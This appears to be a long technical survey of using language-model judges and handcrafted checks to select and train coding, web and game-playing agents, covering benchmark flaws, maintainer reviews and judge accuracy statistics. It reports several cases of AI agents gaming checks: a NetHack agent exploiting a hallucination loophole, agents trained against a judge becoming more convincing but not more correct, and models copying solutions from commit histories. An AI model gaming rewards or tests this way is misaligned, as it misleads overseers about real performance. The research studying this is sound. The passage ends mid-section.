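In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra tried to make a model's reasoning about code more reliable. The model sees two patches for the same issue and decides whether they would produce the same test results. It can search the repository and read the tests but cannot run the project's code. In one version of the experiment it reasons freely, and in the other it must fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing every test through the code, and, if it thinks the results would differ, naming a test that one patch would pass and the other would fail.

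One pair of patches shows how the template can help. Both tried to make Django print the last two digits of a year. The first passed a number to `format`, but the same file defined its own `format` that expected a date, so the patch would crash. Without the template, the model assumed that this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found the problem.

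On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and nearly tripled the number of steps the model took. The reported percentages imply that both patches passed in 100 of these pairs and exactly one passed in the other 70. Correct verdicts rose from 78 to 93 on the first group but only from 55 to 58 on the second. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising that two different patches both work, which does little for a selector that can submit either one.

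In a second test, the model compared 200 agent-written patches with the reference patches. Accuracy was 93.0% with the template, 87.0% without it, and 73% for a rule that measured how similar the two texts were. The rule used the threshold that worked best on those same 200 patches, so it would probably do worse on others. The model could again read the hidden tests, and this time it also had the correct solution, so 93% is not an estimate of how often a pairwise judge would choose the right patch for a new issue.

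### What the combined method costs

Later coding agents adopted R2E-Gym's combination of tests and a verifier, and Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured its token use in *LatentSift*. In the usual version, a verifier model first reads every trajectory and drops half of them. Regression tests and then generated tests narrow down the rest, and the remaining trajectory with the highest verifier score is selected. For 16 attempts by DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent, this selection process used about 1.04 million tokens per task, compared with about 850,000 for generating the attempts.

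Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with a filter that requires no extra tokens. The filter takes the internal values that the agent's model computes for each piece of text as it works, and checks whether they are closer to those from past successes or past failures. This cut the tokens spent on selection by 62%. The success rate went from 59.26% to 60.06%, a difference of four tasks, which is best read as no change.

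The filter could replace the verifier because the first stage's task is easy. When at least one of the 16 patches was correct, the half the verifier kept contained a correct one 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the new filter and 93.2% for a random half.

A simple handcrafted rule, keeping the trajectories with the fewest steps, also did well here. It gave a final success rate of 58.4% for DeepSWE-Preview, less than a percentage point below the verifier model, and 47.6% for R2E-Gym's own agent, a point above its verifier. With this many attempts, a developer can discard the weakest half with little computation and use the judge only for the final choice.

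### Checkers that agents write for themselves

Generated tests have remained unreliable as models have improved. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write, for each task, a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. The models received only what an agent solving the task would receive. The benchmark has 222 tasks, 47 of them from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly 5,000 solutions for the programs to judge.

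The checkers rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. On the code tasks, average acceptance was 40.2%. The benchmark's main score is s − f, where s is the share of valid solutions accepted and f is the share of invalid solutions not rejected. The equivalent pairwise accuracy is ½ + (s − f)/2. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6-astra, scored 62.1, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of about 81%, and the weakest scored 10.6, equivalent to about 55%. The researchers constructed the solutions, including deliberate attacks, so accuracy on an agent's real attempts could differ.

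Most of the wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. For instance, two checkers for an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib rejected any patch that changed a directory the task allowed agents to edit, and so failed all four valid patches. The agents had tested their checkers only on patches to other directories, so the tests missed the mistake.

Such a checker does less damage in selection than its acceptance rate suggests, because it ties every pair and a judge can then decide. It would do much more damage in training, since no correct attempt would ever earn a reward. A toxic test is more dangerous in selection because it ranks the wrong attempt higher, so the pair never reaches the judge.

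### Faults in the hidden tests

All these experiments treat the hidden tests as correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not specify. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three, because the original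 developer had fixed all three in one change.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI audited. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Flaws may be more common in the mixed pairs (one pass and one failure) that researchers use to test judges, because those pairs also come from tasks with inconsistent results. However, a test that rejects almost every honest fix produces mostly failures and therefore few mixed pairs.

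Such flaws lower a good judge's measured accuracy. Suppose that in 20% of mixed pairs both patches are valid, but one failed the tests because of a name. A judge has no reason to prefer the one that passed, so it agrees with the tests about half the time. If it is right on 85% of the remaining pairs, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78%.

Contamination can instead raise a judge's score on this benchmark without making it any better at judging new code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference solution or details of the problem text for some tasks, evidently from their training data. A judge that has memorised the reference solution may recognise the patch that resembles it, for example by a function name that only the tests require.

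OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and for 4.1% according to the automated review. NVIDIA's gain of 2.4 points from pairwise selection on SWE-Bench Pro is small compared with these error rates.

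The software that runs the tests can be faulty as well. Yin and colleagues dropped all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks they examined. In 35 of them, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. They also dropped three SWE-bench tasks, where errors in reading the results allowed a patch that changed nothing to pass.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

A project can reject a patch even if it passes sound tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

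The reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had functional faults that the tests missed, because they broke other code or did not fix the issue.

Maintainers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

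The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The reviewers worked without the projects' automatic checks, and the agents could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related hypothesis about real projects, that merge and rejection outcomes don't reliably measure an agent's ability unless researchers also consider what happened during the review.

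METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, whereas METR counted patches that the tests rejected and a maintainer would have merged. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as 19% of issues.

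### When to run the code and when to ask a judge

If running a patch shows that it crashes, or that it breaks something the issue or the project requires, that result should outrank any judge's verdict. When reasoning freely, the model called a faulty Django patch equivalent to a working one, and running the patch once would have exposed the fault. Regression tests are especially trustworthy because the project's developers wrote them and the original code passed them. Adding them to R2E-Gym's verifier raised its result from 42.9% to 47.4%, before any generated tests were added.

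A failed generated test is weaker evidence and should count against a patch only if the test also fails on the original code, at least one candidate passes it, and the issue requires the behavior it checks. A program can confirm the first two conditions, but the third requires reading the issue, which a judge can do. A test for `get_annotation` would meet the first two conditions if one agent happened to guess the name, but a careful judge should see that the issue doesn't require that name.

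A judge is also useful when nobody can get the project to run, or when the trajectory contains something the final code doesn't show. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied solution passes the tests, and a judge that sees only the patch can't detect the copying, but one that reads the trajectory can find the command that retrieved the solution.

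Of these selectors, only a judge can rank patches that all pass every available test, and METR's results suggest that many such patches differ in ways that maintainers care about. None of these studies measured whether a pairwise judge picks the patch that a maintainer would merge. METR's reviews could provide the labels for measuring this, because five models attempted the same issues and the maintainers accepted some of the passing patches and rejected others.

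## Experiments that train agents on a judge's comparisons

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts can make a mistake that the judge regularly makes part of how the agent behaves, whereas a mistake in selecting among finished attempts affects only one result.

### How win rates replace a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's model to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A negative advantage makes the actions in that attempt less likely.

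A judge's comparisons can replace the reward. Suppose an agent tries the cereal task four times. The order run buys the right box, the cart run leaves it in the cart, a third attempt puts the wrong cereal in the cart, and a fourth never finds any cereal. A judge that compares every pair correctly gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Averaging Yu's labels of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives advantages of +1, +⅓, −⅓ and −1. A check of the shop's database would give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.73 for the order run and −0.58 for each of the other three.

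When every attempt fails, the agent can learn only from the comparisons. But if no attempt ends in buying the cereal, the one that got as far as the cart receives the same +1 that a completed purchase would have earned.

Discarding the size of the rewards did little harm in Yu's tests with perfect comparisons, which a program generated from the true rewards. On four simulated control tasks, agents trained on comparisons did not perform significantly differently from agents trained with GRPO on the rewards themselves. The results were precise enough to call the two methods equivalent only on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on comparisons did about a third as well as PPO, an older method that also trains a network to predict future rewards.

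Developers can also fit a numerical reward model to the comparisons and train the agent on its output. On LunarLander, this gave an average return of 205, compared with 262 for using the comparisons directly. The fitted model reproduced only about 70% of the comparisons. On the other three tasks, neither approach was clearly better.

### Motif: preferences over game messages

The earlier experiments with language models as judges trained agents on rewards fitted to the judge's comparisons. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short text message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages and chose the better one or neither, so it judged single moments and never saw a whole trajectory. A small network then learned a reward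 for each message from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. *Motif* set the lower half of these rewards to zero and reduced a message's reward each time it recurred within a game.

Agents trained only on the reward from Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Agents earn points for reaching deeper levels, so those trained on the score rushed downstairs and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters and lived longer. Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors and finding passages, so these agents were also rewarded for steps that usually lead to progress. Agents that received the same reward for every message weren't competitive, which shows that the content of the preferences mattered.

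Killing the player's own pet earns points, and agents trained on the score did so 99% of the time. Agents trained on a reward based on Llama 2's preferences did so 33% of the time, though this rate varied widely between runs.

The unintended behaviour appeared in a task to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both Llama 2's reward and a reward for finding the oracle succeeded about 30% of the time, whereas no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. They then stayed near a monster without attacking until it happened to look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

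The handcrafted check was at fault because it tested what the agent saw, not where it was. An agent trained on that check alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues think Llama 2's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could then use to exploit the check. They call this misalignment by composition because two rewards that don't cause the problem separately can cause it together.

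A reworded judging prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The researchers also changed the check so that success during a hallucination didn't count, and the agent still solved the task, though less often. Changing the check is the more dependable fix, because the new prompt didn't mention hallucinations and nobody could have predicted that the rewording would help.

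*Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to whole trajectories by having language models compare short descriptions of attempts at small grid puzzles. In a puzzle where the agent had to unlock a door, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking for the key to be dropped exactly three times, and the agent learned to drop it close to three times. In a puzzle with a strip of lava, an agent trained on the model's preferences did better than one trained on the original reward, while adding a hand-written penalty for failure could give worse results than the original reward. The reward network received only a few numbers that the researchers had chosen, such as success, steps taken and key drops. It is easy to write a rule using those numbers, and in the key task a baseline that penalised the squared difference from three drops did nearly as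 well.

### Comparing and scoring on LunarLander

Yu measured whether a language model gives better training labels when it compares trajectories than when it scores them. For each of 279 moments in LunarLander games, a program described in words how each trajectory in a group continued, including its positions, engine use and ending. Two Gemini models judged the 2,046 descriptions in three ways, and Yu checked their verdicts against the game's hand-written reward, counting ties as half.

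| Format | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score each description from 0 to 10 | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank the whole group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two descriptions | 65.2% | 66.0% |

On the pairs the models compared directly, comparing beat scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 points for Flash. Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 and 10.5 points. Ranking took two calls per group of about seven descriptions, while scoring took one call per description, so extra calls can't explain ranking's lead. When ranking, the models read each description twice, in two different orders, which may have helped a little.

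Ties account for much of the gap, as they did in best-of-N selection. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores tied on half of the pairs, whereas its rankings tied on only 2.7%. But the figures also imply that when Flash's scores differed, they were right only about 61% of the time. Flash, the stronger model, ranked more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored less accurately.

None of these accuracies is high, partly because every format was close to chance when two trajectories were nearly equal. The models and the reward also used different criteria for what counts as a landing. Both models ranked pairs almost perfectly when one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, but they agreed with the reward on only 62% to 66% of pairs when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time.

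In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs, but the game withheld its landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The prompt gave the goal as coming to rest on the pad and didn't mention switching the engines off, so a judge could reasonably call both attempts successful. The prompt did ask for little fuel use, which gave the judge some reason to prefer the lander that had shut its engines off. Even so, the measured accuracy partly reflects a detail of the hand-written reward that the prompt left out.

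### LunarLeft: a requirement the reward omits

Yu's LunarLeft experiment tests whether an agent can learn from a judge's labels. It adds to LunarLander the requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. The original hand-written reward does not include this requirement, while the true objective subtracts 80 points when an episode ends on the right without a crash. Flash-Lite received the goal and the requirement in words, and every 20 steps it ranked the trajectories still running. These rankings were the agent's only training signal.

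The table shows results from the last stage of training. "Perfect comparisons" are labels that a program computed from the true objective, also every 20 steps. The first three rows average ten runs each, and the judge's rows average five each.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Ended on the left, if no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, with PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective, with PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
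| Perfect comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | none to count |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the fuller descriptions, the agent learned the requirement in all five runs, and between 97% and 100% of its non-crash endings were on the left. Agents trained on the hand-written reward ended on the left about half the time, as expected if they had no preference. So adding two sentences to the judge's prompt can train an agent to meet a requirement that the reward leaves out.

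The judge's comparisons were much less effective at training agents to land. Only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% under perfect comparisons, while 30% ended in a crash and 43% ran out of time. Results varied so much between runs that the 95% interval for the landing rate extends from zero to 59%. Landings on the left therefore made up at most 27% of the episodes. For the hand-written reward, multiplying 81% by 52% gives a rough estimate of 42%. By that estimate, the hand-written reward produced more landings on the left than the judge's comparisons did, even though it ignored that requirement.

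The timeouts may make the judge's result look worse than it was. Yu does not report how many of them were landers standing with their engines firing, but if it was again three-quarters, about 60% of episodes would have ended with the craft safely on its legs. The judge had little reason to discourage landers from firing their engines after landing.

The first pilot failed, with every episode of every run ending in a crash. Before training, Yu had checked that the judge preferred a landing on the left to one on the right, which it did in 98% of pairs. But an untrained agent crashes almost every time, so the judge usually had to compare two crashes instead of a left landing and a right one. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so a near-landing could look the same as a high-speed impact.

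Adding those details raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%. On nearly equal crashes it stayed at 53%, close to chance. This is a small improvement for such a large difference in the training outcome. The agent may improve only once the accuracy of the labels passes some threshold. Or the first descriptions may have caused a consistent error that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Without the speed, for example, the judge could have ranked crashes by which side they happened on, because the prompt asked for the left. Yu did not test either explanation.

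*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar gap between a calibration set and actual use. A judging prompt tuned on 15 code directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. For training, developers should take the calibration pairs from the agent's own attempts and draw new ones as the agent improves. A judge that can't tell two crashes apart may be good enough later, when most comparisons are between landings.

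### ArenaRL: tournaments instead of scores

Researchers have also used comparisons to train language-model agents on tasks with no correct answer to check. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to plan trips and to research and write reports. They argue that pointwise scores stop working as an agent improves, because its attempts become alike and the judge scores them all within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When they scored one group of attempts repeatedly, the scores for a single attempt varied about as much as those for different attempts. When the spread within a group is small, GRPO magnifies these random differences into full-sized updates.

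Ranking alone doesn't remove this problem. ArenaRL gives the best of N attempts a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between. So even a group of nearly identical attempts produces full-sized updates, based on whatever order the judge puts them in. The method helps only if the judge is better at comparing similar attempts than at scoring them, but in Yu's measurements no format was much better than chance on the closest pairs.

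ArenaRL's judge scores both the agent's process and its answer against a rubric. For travel, 60% of the score depends on the breadth, relevance and detail of the tool calls, and 40% on the answer's relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity. The prompt tells the judge to consider the calls the agent actually made and not its analysis of the results, which should make empty claims about research less useful to the agent. For research reports, process and answer count equally. The program runs the judge on each pair in both orders and adds up the scores.

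Comparing every pair slows training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with all pairs took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues tested five tournaments on groups of eight travel plans. The last column shows how often the trained agent's plans beat fixed reference plans from a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

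| Tournament | Method | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor | Each attempt meets one reference attempt, made without random sampling | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | Three rounds between attempts with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Random draw, out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | The anchor method sets the draw, then out after one loss | 14 | 32.5% |
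| Round robin | Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

All five greatly improved the agent. Seeding keeps two good attempts from meeting in the first round, and Zhang and colleagues chose the seeded version because it nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. But with 250 test requests, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the order of the last three is uncertain. A round robin doesn't necessarily give the best results. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trained models to write long answers, repeated small-group tournaments scored 6 points higher than comparing all pairs and used 21 judge calls per question instead of 28.

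ArenaRL gave these results with larger groups of 16 for the travel and writing tasks. The two baselines, GRPO and its variant GSPO, used pointwise scores from the same judge.

| Measure | Before | GRPO | GSPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research, valid answers | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Research, win rate among valid answers | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
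| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

These are large gains, but ArenaRL differed from the GRPO and GSPO baselines in what its reward covered as well as in its training method. The baselines were rewarded only for the answer, while ArenaRL's reward also covered the tool calls. The final travel and research evaluations covered both, so only ArenaRL had trained on everything they measured. The difference in valid answers may have the same cause. Research agents often failed because their searches filled the model's context before they could answer, and ArenaRL's rubric penalizes redundant searches.

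The writing results are better evidence for comparison itself, because those benchmarks score only the finished text, which is what the baselines had trained on. ArenaRL still scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO. But its reward again included a rating of the model's planning, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of comparison either.

Another weakness is that Qwen3-Max, which made the comparisons during training, was also one of the two judges in the travel and research evaluations. The other was Claude 4 Sonnet, and the reported win rates average the two. An agent that had learned Qwen3-Max's particular preferences would therefore raise its win rate with that judge without becoming more useful. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the agent's win rate on travel under Claude had not risen above 16.4%, Qwen3-Max would have had to prefer its plans 67% of the time to produce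 the reported average. Publishing the two judges' results separately would show whether the agent improved under both.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the model judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time. This supports the evaluation in general, but a single figure doesn't show whether the judges were as reliable on ArenaRL's plans as on the others. Results from Amap, a Chinese mapping service, depend less on the judge. The trained model got better at finding places that met explicit criteria, with accuracy apparently rising from 75% to 83%, and a business measure for open-ended planning rose from 69% to 80%. These figures show that the training was useful in practice, but not how it compares with training on scores.

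One of the sample plans shows what a judge can miss. The task was to plan a two-day hiking trip near Chengdu for two people, with a budget of 600 yuan each. Unlike the earlier agent, the trained agent looked up the main sights one by one and planned a route through them. It then gave a total cost of 460 to 610 yuan per person, but the items it listed add up to 560 to 860 yuan. A few lines of code could have checked the sum, and it would be easy to combine a budget rule with a judge that assesses the rest of the plan.

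### Adding comparisons to an answer check

Where answers can be checked, comparisons can supplement the check, much as Kwok and colleagues added their verifier's scores to the reward for mathematics problems. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching. The main reward is based on how closely the agent's answer matches the stored one. If all the attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, this reward doesn't distinguish a careful search from a lucky or wasteful one.

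A language model compares good and bad attempts and writes general criteria for searching, such as how to phrase queries and when to stop. A judge then compares selected pairs of attempts on two of these criteria at a time. The program converts the wins and ties into a score, subtracts the group's average, and adds a fixed multiple of the result to the main reward. This restored a training signal to up to 42% of the groups in which every attempt had the same outcome.

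The measured benefit depends on how the answers are scored. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over four sets of questions was 4.2 points above the best baseline when a language model judged the answers, but only 1.8 points above it under exact match. Exact match may understate the gain, and the model judge may be too lenient.

ARBOR also discards a criterion when its scores no longer vary between attempts or no longer correlate with correct answers. The correlation test partly protects against an agent that learns to look thorough without answering better, as long as the stored answers are right.

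### When training exploits the judge's errors

Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so when a judge mistakenly favors a behavior, the agent will tend to repeat that behavior. Yu's experiments include a clear case. A small network learned from comparisons to predict how good each action was, and in one version the agent trained on these predictions instead of the comparisons. It learned faster at first than in any other version, then got steadily worse. On HalfCheetah it finished with a return of 798, compared with 1,481 for training directly on the comparisons.

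The network's pairwise accuracy stayed at about 67% throughout. That figure measured how well it told good situations from bad ones, but the agent was exploiting its errors about actions. When Yu kept the observed comparisons and used a similar network only to correct for the situation each trajectory was in, the decline didn't occur and the return rose to 2,196.

Language-model judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems with a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. The training judge assessed one answer at a time. A pairwise judge might notice an error by comparing an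 attempt with a correct one, but if every attempt in the group is wrong, it would reward the most convincing one.

A stronger judge seems to slow this exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) found that, among judges from the same model family, training exploited the weaker ones faster. The kind of error also matters. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the trained model picked up systematic errors, such as a judge regularly rejecting a certain type of correct answer. When several judges served as a jury, the model picked up the errors they shared.

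*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that the effect of a wrong reward depends on what the agent currently does, and that some errors hardly affect training. LunarLeft fits this result. The agent there always crashed, so confusion between two crashes was disastrous for it, but it would not have been affected if the confusion had been between two perfect landings.

Win rates also make it harder to notice when an agent is exploiting the judge. Zhou could see the judge's pass rate rise while accuracy stayed flat, but the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good the attempts are. Developers can have the judge compare new attempts with those of a fixed earlier version of the agent. That win rate would rise whether the agent was improving or exploiting the judge, so developers also need to check an outcome that the judge doesn't decide, such as whether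 the order for the cereal is in the shop's database.

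## Studies that check rules and judges against expert verdicts

A check of the shop's database is also a handcrafted measure, so it can be wrong too. Researchers measure how often rules and judges err by comparing their verdicts with those of people who have studied the same trajectories and decided which ones succeeded. Nearly all the judges in these studies are pointwise, meaning they pass or fail one trajectory at a time, but their error rates still give a rough idea of how well they would choose between two attempts.

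### Who labels the runs and which pairs count

Lù and colleagues used experts who research web agents. The experts could open the website when screenshots weren't enough, and they discussed unclear cases until they agreed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, had three people label the same 100 runs separately and took the majority verdict. Any two of them agreed on 89.3% of the runs on average, the same rate as between two of Lù and colleagues' annotators. If labellers err independently and equally often, that rate means that each is wrong about 6% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 94% against one person's labels. A majority of three would be wrong about 1% of the time, or more if people mislabel the same unclear runs, as they often do.

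Labels for single runs are enough to test a pairwise judge, because they show which pairs contain one success and one failure. Some tasks have more of these pairs than others. Computing the judge's accuracy on each task and then averaging across tasks gives equal weight to every task with at least one such pair.

Runs of the same task also aren't independent evidence, since one ambiguous instruction can cause an error on all of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 931 runs of phone agents but only 289 tasks, so they calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random instead of single runs. If a judge's errors on runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 931 runs would carry about as much information as 440 independent ones.

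Grouping runs by task also matters when developers tune a judge. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) improved a judge's rubric on one set of runs and tested it on another set with no tasks in common. If the sets had shared tasks, the rubric could have done well by describing the right answers to those tasks.

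### Precision, recall and agreement by chance

A measure's precision is the share of runs it passes that really succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it passes. Many studies combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. F1 does not count correctly rejected failures, so a judge that passes everything still gets an F1 of 67% when half the runs succeed.

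Simple agreement can mislead even more. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), agents answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in software projects. Two automatic measures decided whether each answer was based on what the agent had found. One was a rule that every name, file path and number in the answer must appear in a tool's output, and the other was a judge that read the whole trajectory. The two agreed on a seemingly respectable 77.6% of 1,917 runs.

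However, the rule passed only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two unrelated measures with those pass rates would agree on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4% of runs, mostly because both usually say no. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement two raters fill:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

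Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. A program that rejected every answer would agree with this judge 93.6% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Elkoussy and Perez's figures contradict their conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If the judge accepted only answers that also passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed on 85.5% of the runs. The reported agreement implies that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so the rule rejected more than half of those the judge accepted. No expert labelled these runs, so the comparison can't show which measure was right.

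High agreement means more when the two verdicts are about equally common. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write tools for finding bugs, compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts with the majority verdict of three annotators. The model and the majority agreed on 92.67% of 600 items. Each gave a positive verdict on a little over half of the items, so chance agreement was only 50.6% and kappa was 0.85.

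Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common success is. For example, a judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures has a kappa of 0.80 if half the runs succeed but 0.43 if only 5% do, although its pairwise accuracy is 90% in both cases. Studies with different success rates are therefore easier to compare when they report the shares of successes and of failures that the judge passes.

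### AgentRewardBench: rules and judges on web tasks

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 1,302 trajectories of four agents on five sets of web tasks. They set aside 196 for development and used the other 1,106 to test 12 judges and the tasks' official rules. The experts marked 295 of those 1,106 trajectories (26.7%) as successes.

No judge had a precision above 70%. The best was GPT-4o when it received the final accessibility tree with the agent's reasoning and actions. The counts and the last three rows in this table are calculated from the reported precision, recall and success rates.

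| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Runs passed | 197 | 351 |
| Failures passed, out of 811 | 32 | 106 |
| Agreement with the experts | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 76% | 85% |

The rules and the judge agreed with the experts almost equally often. The rules missed more successes (130, compared with 50 for the judge), but the judge passed more than three times as many failures as the rules did.

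The pairwise figures come from the formula for pass/fail checks, which uses the share of successes and the share of failures that a measure passes. The judge passes 83.1% of successes and 13.1% of failures, while the rules pass 55.9% and 3.9%. The pairwise figures depend little on the success rate. If 30% of the runs had succeeded, the same precision and recall would give 84% for the judge and 76% for the rules.

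The judge selects the successful run in mixed pairs more often than the rules do, despite its lower precision, because it leaves fewer ties. If the verdicts on the two runs are independent, the rules would tie on about 44% of mixed pairs, nearly always by rejecting both runs, and the judge would tie on 26%. When either method selects a run, it selects the successful one about 97% of the time.

These conversions assume that the error rates over all runs also hold for the runs in mixed pairs. That is doubtful, because a judge can look good overall just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Calculating the figures separately for each set of tasks removes part of this problem:

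| Task set | Runs | Successes | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copies of common websites) | 310 | 119 | 72% | 83% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 276 | 79 | 77% | 83% |
| WorkArena (simple tasks in office software) | 64 | 37 | 96% | 94% |
| WorkArena++ (longer tasks in the same software) | 348 | 52 | 69% | 75% |
| AssistantBench (searches on the open web) | 108 | 8 | 55% | 93% |

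The judge still leads on the three largest sets, though by less than in the pooled figures on two of them. On WorkArena the rules passed none of the failed trajectories and 92% of the successful ones, so handcrafted checks can work very well for well-defined tasks in a single application. AssistantBench had only eight successes, too few for a reliable comparison.

The judge is also pointwise, and a pairwise judge might break many of the ties. Each agent attempted each task only once, so mixed pairs from this data would compare different agents. Two attempts by the same agent may be more alike and harder to tell apart.

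### Two measures that agree on the wrong ranking

All three methods scored the same runs of 78 WebArena tasks by the agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL:

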